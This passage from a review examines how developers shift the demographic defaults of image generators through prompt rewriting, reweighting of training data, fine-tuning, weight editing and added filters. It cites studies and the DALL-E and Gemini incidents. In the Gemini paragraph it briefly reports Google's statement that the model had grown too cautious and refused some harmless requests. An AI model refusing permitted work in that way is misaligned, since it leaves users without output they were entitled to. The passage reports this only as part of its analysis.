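Safe Latent Diffusion steers the model at each step of generation instead of changing the prompt. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method, Fair Diffusion, which adds a fairness term to the usual guidance formula.

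For a prompt such as "a firefighter", it works as follows:

1. The program finds "firefighter" in a lookup table of concepts that need correction.
2. It chooses a direction at random, using proportions that the user has set.
3. If it chooses "female", the fairness term pushes the picture towards "female" and away from "male" at each step. Otherwise, it does the reverse.

With the proportions set at 50%, about half the firefighters should be women. A user who wants to match a real workforce could choose another figure. Setting the proportions explicitly is more transparent than relying on a hidden default, and it requires no retraining. But someone who wants a single picture of a woman would do better to ask for one, because the random choice controls only the mix across many pictures.

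The table is also a weakness, because any concept missing from it keeps its default. The researchers' definition of fairness requires attributes that people can define, measure and separate, and when several attributes are corrected at once, they can interfere with each other. Even a successful correction may leave other stereotypes in place. Chakraborty and colleagues found that Fair Diffusion could increase differences in what men and women were shown doing at work.

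Fair Diffusion was designed for new pictures, where the person's identity isn't already fixed. Randomly choosing a gender for someone in an uploaded photograph would cause identity drift. The same kind of steering could be more useful when a model fills in the body below a cropped portrait, for example by making bare legs less likely for everyone, but this would need to be tested separately.

### Words added by the provider

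A provider can also override a default for everyone by changing prompts before they reach the image model. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would produce more diverse people when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. Users soon found hints that hidden words were being added to their prompts. When they asked for a person holding a sign but didn't specify its text, the sign sometimes read "black" or "female".

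Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E's pictures of people in various occupations showed a range of skin tones and genders. But the improvement was narrow. The prompt "A happy couple" still produced couples who appeared to be a man and a woman, and when the prompt asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the visibly disabled person seemed to be listening to someone else. OpenAI had also filtered and rebalanced the training data, so the researchers could not tell how much each measure contributed.

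In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in uniform. Pictures of America's founding fathers had similar errors. Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It also said the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google's explanation did not establish how much of the problem came from added prompt words and how much from training.

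A simple model shows why adding identities to prompts can replace one default with another. Suppose the image model would show a certain group in a share p of pictures. The provider adds an identity to a share q of prompts, and a share t of those additions name that group. If the model always follows the added words, the group's share of the pictures becomes:

new share = (1 − q) × p + q × t

Suppose 5% of a model's pictures of CEOs would show women. If the provider adds words to 80% of prompts, including "woman" in half of those cases, the share rises to 41%. Suppose instead that the prompt is for German soldiers in 1943 and the model would otherwise show no Black or Asian people. If the provider adds words at the same rate and names one of those groups in half of those cases, 40% of the pictures would show Black or Asian soldiers.

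The rule fails because it treats every prompt that doesn't mention race as if race were open. "1943" and "German soldier" are strong evidence about who should appear, but the provider adds words to the prompt without considering that evidence. The image model then treats the added words as if the user had written them. The default now comes from a policy instead of training, but users still get content that they did not choose and may not be able to trace.

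A better rule would add variety only when the context leaves the person's identity open, and would keep any identity the user specifies. The system could also show users the rewritten prompt so they could correct it. Deciding what the context leaves open still requires historical and cultural knowledge, so a language model that rewrites prompts can introduce its own defaults.

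## Whether retraining the model overrides the default

Prompts, reference images and rewriting rules all leave the model unchanged. Developers also have four main ways to change the model, or attach something to it, so that users get a different default without typing anything.

| Intervention | What the developer changes |
|---|---|
| Training data | The pictures the model learns from, or how much each one counts |
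| Fine-tuning | Some of the model's weights, through further training towards chosen proportions |
| Weight editing | A few weight matrices, by direct calculation |
| Added module or filter | Nothing in the original model, but a small network corrects its input or checks its output |

Almost all the evidence comes from models that generate pictures of people from text.

### Filtering and reweighting the data

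Removing unwanted images from the training data can create a new default. Before training DALL-E 2, released in 2022, OpenAI used classifiers to filter out violent and sexual images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a test with two copies of another image model, GLIDE, one trained on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full dataset produced more images of men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered version produced almost only men.

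The filters had removed more pictures of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggests that the collection showed women in more sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers may have been biased too. It had also tuned the filters to miss as little as possible, so most of the images they removed were acceptable.

These percentages are too small to explain the all-male CEOs on their own. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have made up 48% of the mentions after it. The filters may have removed a larger share of the pictures that would have taught the model what a female CEO looks like, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance.

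OpenAI repaired the damage by reweighting the remaining pictures. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one, but counting each dog picture twice in training restores the balance. To do this without listing every category, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full or the filtered collection, and used its answer to set the weight:

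weight = P(full collection | picture) / P(filtered collection | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% probability of coming from the full collection, the picture gets a weight of 4. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories instead of reproducing the filter exactly. The weights brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" to within about 1% of their original values, and a model fine-tuned with them behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data.

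Reweighting could at most undo the effect of the filter, and the unfiltered model already drew mostly men as CEOs. It also could not restore a kind of picture that the filter had removed completely. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexualisation. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this reduced the model's bias against generating women.

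Even balanced training data may not produce a balanced default. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports equal numbers of men and women in a sample of 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, which it describes as Stable Diffusion's training data. But 65% of the people that Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) generated for "a photo of a person" were men. The sample included only high-resolution pictures with certain caption words, so it may not match the full training data.

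### Filling gaps in the data with generated pictures

A developer who lacks pictures of some group could generate more, but those pictures would reflect the generating model's defaults. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with inpainting in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*. They wanted training photographs in which a person's gender was unrelated to anything else in the scene. Balancing the labelled objects one at a time doesn't achieve this, because men may still appear more often with a particular combination of objects or colours. The researchers therefore masked the people in each photograph and had a model paint in a man in one version and a woman in another, with the same background.

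The inpainting model sometimes changed what people were holding or the colours around them. To limit this, the researchers generated 30 versions for each gender and ranked them with three filters. The first measured how well the picture matched the prompt. The second checked whether the detected objects were the same as in the original, and the third shrank both pictures to 14×14 pixels and checked whether their colours matched. The researchers kept the version with the best combined rank. Human raters then compared 300 originals with their inpainted versions.

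| What raters compared with the original | Match without filters | Match with all three filters |
|---|---|---|
| Objects held or nearby | 9% | 57% |
| Colour of the objects | 7% | 46% |
| Skin tone | 18% | 29% |
| Gender | 94% | 95% |

The filters helped a lot, but even the best of 30 versions often differed from the original. Skin tone is a strict test because raters chose from ten shades, and a difference of one shade may have counted as a mismatch.

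Mixing real and inpainted photographs caused another problem. The original collection had more men than women, so most of the people added by inpainting were women, and a model could learn to associate traces of inpainting with women. To check this, Hirota and colleagues inpainted random body parts in the test photographs, which left the gender balance unchanged. One model trained on the mixture predicted 3.7 men for every woman on the original photographs but only 1.5 on the altered ones. With training on inpainted pictures only, the ratio barely changed, from 1.9 to 1.8.

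Hirota and colleagues trained programs that recognise objects and write captions, not image generators. A generator could plausibly learn the same false association, but they didn't test this.

### Fine-tuning towards chosen proportions

Ordinary training rewards a model for matching its examples one by one, so it has no direct way to ask for "half women". Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, designed a loss that scores a whole batch of pictures:

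1. The model generates a batch for one prompt, such as a request for the face of an electrician.
2. A classifier estimates the gender or race of each face.
3. A program finds the smallest set of changes that would give the batch the target proportions.
4. Training pushes those faces towards their new categories, skipping any whose target is uncertain.

If a batch has eight men and two women and the target is an even split, the program will tend to pick the three men whose faces the classifier finds least clearly male. The full loss is:

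loss = distance from the target + λ₁ × change from the original pictures + λ₂ × unrealistic faces

The last two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, discourage the model from ruining the picture to meet the target. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. They measured the average difference between the shares of each pair of groups. An even split scores 0, and the maximum is 1 for two genders, 0.5 for four racial groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations.

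| Version | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap across combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuned for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

A gender gap of 0.67 means a split of about 84 to 16, and a gap of 0.16 means 58 to 42. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can change a default for occupations outside the training list. The race result is less complete than it looks. The classifiers struggled to distinguish White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces, so Shen and colleagues merged them into one group. A model could therefore score perfectly without drawing any Middle Eastern or Latino people.

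The target can also be uneven. In another test, Shen and colleagues asked for 25% older people in every occupation while balancing gender and race, and got an average of 24.8%.

AlDahoul and colleagues let users set the proportions in a simpler way. They fine-tuned 12 versions of SDXL, one for each combination of six races and two genders. For each picture, a program picks a version at random, in the user's chosen proportions. With equal proportions, the prompt "a photo of a person" produced men and women equally often and the six races almost equally often. The original model had produced Asian people only 3% of the time.

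Each of the 12 versions mostly draws one kind of person, so the balance comes from the random choice, as in Fair Diffusion. The versions also learned from SDXL's pictures, so they can inherit its stereotypes about what each group looks like. In one small sample, for instance, SDXL gave every Middle Eastern man a beard. The researchers addressed this separately by fine-tuning SDXL on real photographs, which made faces within each race more varied.

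AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether such pictures affect the people who see them. In a preregistered survey experiment, participants looked at six pictures of people in one profession and then estimated, for example, what percentage of US accountants are men. Those who saw only men gave higher estimates than people who saw no pictures, while those who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. Similar tests on beards and head coverings among Middle Eastern people gave the same pattern. In the test on race, varied pictures lowered estimates of how many workers are White, but all-White pictures had no significant effect. Telling participants that the pictures were AI-generated made no detectable difference.

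The experiment is good evidence that a few pictures can shift an immediate estimate, but it doesn't show that the shift lasts or changes how people treat one another. A lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate either, since some professions are mostly male.

### Fine-tuning that sexualises women

Anyone with a suitable computer can fine-tune an open model, and many people have done so in ways that strengthen its bias. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, studied CivitAI, a site where users share their own variants of image models. They prompted the ten most downloaded stand-alone models with the single words "woman" and "man", using the same settings and starting noise. The models mostly drew women nude, while men often appeared in professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, from which most of the variants derive, showed the same bias less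 strongly.

The test used one fixed starting point, so it can't give a reliable rate for any particular variant. Popularity also reflects what users want, and some of them presumably chose these models to make sexual pictures. But a person who downloads a popular variant for its realistic lighting gets the same default.

Some of this sexualisation may be accidental. Fine-tuning requires captions, and many users have a program write them. Wagner and Cetinic identified the captioning system behind about 11,000 of the site's most downloaded models. More than 70% of these used a vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime image board whose tags include many sexual terms. Among models with readable captions, about half had captions with at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category. A user who wants to teach a model a drawing style can therefore unintentionally teach it sexual associations too.

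### Editing particular weights

Weight editing changes what a word means to the image model without further training. In Stable Diffusion, text affects the picture through cross-attention layers, where weight matrices convert each word's embedding into signals that guide the image. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate a new matrix W that minimises:

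sum over edited words of ‖Wc − target‖² + sum over protected words of ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

Here c is a word's embedding and W_old is the original matrix. The first sum moves the edited words to their new targets, and the second keeps other words as they were. To balance "doctor", the target is the old signal for "doctor" plus adjustable amounts of "male" and "female". Because the equation has an exact solution, each edit takes less than a minute.

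Changing one profession can affect others, so the program works in rounds. It generates sample pictures, counts the men and women in them, adjusts the amounts and recalculates the matrix. Once a profession is within five percentage points of its target, the program moves it to the protected list.

Across 35 professions, the average gender gap fell from 0.67 to 0.22, equivalent to a split of about 61 to 39. Gandikota and colleagues judged the improvement in racial diversity only by eye because they considered automatic race labels too unreliable.

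Shen and colleagues tested Unified Concept Editing and found a much smaller effect on gender than Gandikota and colleagues did, with bias falling only from 0.67 to 0.59. Both studies put the original model at 0.67, and their measures of gender bias are mathematically the same when the target is an even split. However, Shen and colleagues used different occupations and prompts, and researchers may tune a competing method less carefully than their own. Gandikota and colleagues used CLIP both to guide the edits and to measure the results, so their score may include changes that CLIP detects better than people do.

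Editing many concepts can damage the model. Gandikota and colleagues removed up to 100 artists' styles with little loss of quality, but removing 500 made pictures much worse. Later work has mostly tried to improve this kind of removal. *Empty SPACE* (2026) uses a related calculation that produces a sparse matrix, one with many zeros. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replace a single layer between the text encoder and the image generator with one whose features they can switch off separately. This worked on newer models, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, even after several removals in a row.

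These newer methods erase styles and objects instead of balancing groups. Erasing is a poor remedy for many defaults. A developer could erase swimwear from a model to prevent bikinis under blazers, but then a user who asked for a beach photograph couldn't get one.

### Adding a module or a filter

An added module leaves the original weights alone. In 2025, Li, Hu and colleagues, in *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, placed a small network between the text encoder and the image generator of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The encoder may represent "a doctor" as closer to "a male doctor" than to "a female doctor". The network learns to make these distances equal:

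loss = change to the original embeddings + λ × variance of the distances

A detector lets prompts that already specify a gender or race bypass the network, so a request for a female doctor should not change. Training took 50 minutes, and generating 100 pictures took 434 seconds instead of 424.

The bias score for occupations, where lower is fairer, fell from 0.447 to 0.363 for gender and from 0.465 to 0.211 for race. The gender improvement is modest, at about a fifth, probably in part because Li and colleagues trained the network on distances between pieces of text without checking the pictures. Equal distances don't guarantee equal numbers of men and women, because the image generator can have its own associations. Shen and colleagues' loss measures the pictures directly.

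A module can also check the finished picture. During early tests of DALL-E 3, harmless prompts, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic, occasionally produced suggestive images, especially of women. OpenAI added a classifier to detect these images. When it finds one, the system runs the prompt again and uses the classifier to steer generation away from such content. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of suggestive images fell to 0.7%.

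OpenAI's classifier initially missed pictures in which only a small area was unacceptable. The company then trained it on ordinary images with part of a sexual image pasted over a fifth of the picture, and on matching images with harmless patches so that it wouldn't just learn to detect pasting. On 64 unacceptable pictures, many with small problem areas, this training raised detection from 48% to 64%. Checking three crops of each picture instead of one raised it to 78%. In photo expansion, too, the only unacceptable part of a picture can be a small area such as an open blouse.

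### New prompts

Fine-tuning for fairness works best on prompts that resemble the training prompts. In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues trained on one sentence, varying only the occupation. When they tested 40 captions from real web images, the race gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. For "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", the gender gap fell from 0.80 to 0.23, but the race gap fell from 0.45 to 0.31.

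AlDahoul and colleagues' method was more robust, evening out gender and greatly reducing racial differences for words they had not trained on, including "criminal" and "intelligent". This makes sense because the program chooses the race and gender before the model responds to the prompt. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) also reports that its improvements held with a different sentence template in Stable Diffusion 2.1, without retraining.

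Weight edits are more likely to fail on new wording because they target particular words. Gandikota and colleagues found that the prompt "person" produced 50% men, while "successful person" produced 88%. A developer who balances a list of professions may not think to include "successful".

Language models have a similar weakness. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. Models trained on human feedback tended to describe Black people favourably when a prompt named their race, but they still associated African American English with negative traits and less prestigious jobs. As in the earlier tests of GPT-3 with Muslim names, the training had changed how the models responded to an obvious label more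 than it had changed the underlying association.

### Combinations of traits

Balancing one trait can make another less balanced. When Shen and colleagues balanced race alone, the gender gap rose from 0.67 to 0.74. When they balanced race and gender together, older people fell from 20% of the pictures to 15%, until the researchers added a target for age. They had to apply that target within each gender and race, because the model could otherwise have met it by drawing only young White women and old Black men.

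Gandikota and colleagues found that the prompt "a black person" produced 48% men, but "a native american person" produced 96%, so raising the share of Native American people in images of a profession can also raise the share of men. *FairImagen* (2025), which adjusts the prompt's embedding instead of retraining the model, reports that correcting for gender and race together sometimes improved fairness on one and worsened it on the other.

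AlDahoul and colleagues avoid this for race and gender by training a version of the model for each combination, but adding three age groups would raise the number of versions from 12 to 36. Balanced counts also don't guarantee equal treatment, since a model can still show the men working and the women posing, as in the POSE study.

A reward model that favours White subjects could also reverse some of the correction if a product uses it to choose among several pictures.

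### Image quality

Shen and colleagues' pictures matched their prompts as well as before retraining, but the results depended on which part of the model they trained. Training the U-Net, the part that removes noise, sometimes damaged skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but people would see as the other, which meant that training had partly exploited the classifier's errors. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training the text encoder or a short learned prefix to the prompt. A prefix of five learned tokens reduced the gender gap to 0.24, nearly as much as training the text encoder did.

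*LightFair* (2025) also corrects the text encoder. On 16 ordinary prompts written by users, its pictures looked almost identical to the original model's. This is encouraging, but 16 prompts are too few to rule out occasional damage. Fair Mapping had a clearer drawback, since people rated its gender-balanced pictures of occupations as a worse match for the prompt than the original model's (3.1 against 3.7), though slightly more realistic (3.0 against 2.8).

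Similar trade-offs appear in newer models. *FairFlow* (2026) compared several methods on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and its own method had the best average fairness on both. In one comparison, Fair Diffusion produced the most even gender balance but greatly reduced image quality and prompt matching. Another method preserved quality but hardly improved fairness.

### Inpainting and editing

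None of these studies tested whether a correction developed for text-to-image generation still works when the same model completes or edits a photograph. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment on enlarging small faces, where balanced training data helped every method, including posterior sampling. But that experiment used models trained specifically to enlarge faces.

Corrections that act on words are the least likely to transfer to image completion. Someone who expands a cropped portrait of a doctor may leave the prompt blank, so the word "doctor" does not reach the edited weights or the added network. The white coat in the photograph can still trigger the model's associations with doctors. Changes to the training data or to the part of the model that generates the image could affect a blank-prompt completion, but none of these studies measured how much.

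The target would also have to change. An even split between men and women makes sense for the prompt "a doctor", but applying it to uploaded photographs would cause identity drift. For the region below a crop, a suitable target might be for the model to generate bare legs equally rarely for women and men with similar collars. Shen and colleagues' loss could in principle use this target, given a classifier that recognises bare legs.

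An output filter is easier to transfer because it examines the finished picture, however the model made it. But it would need to compare the result with the source photograph to detect lighter skin or a changed face. If the original clothes are outside the crop, no filter can detect that a plausible jacket is the wrong one.
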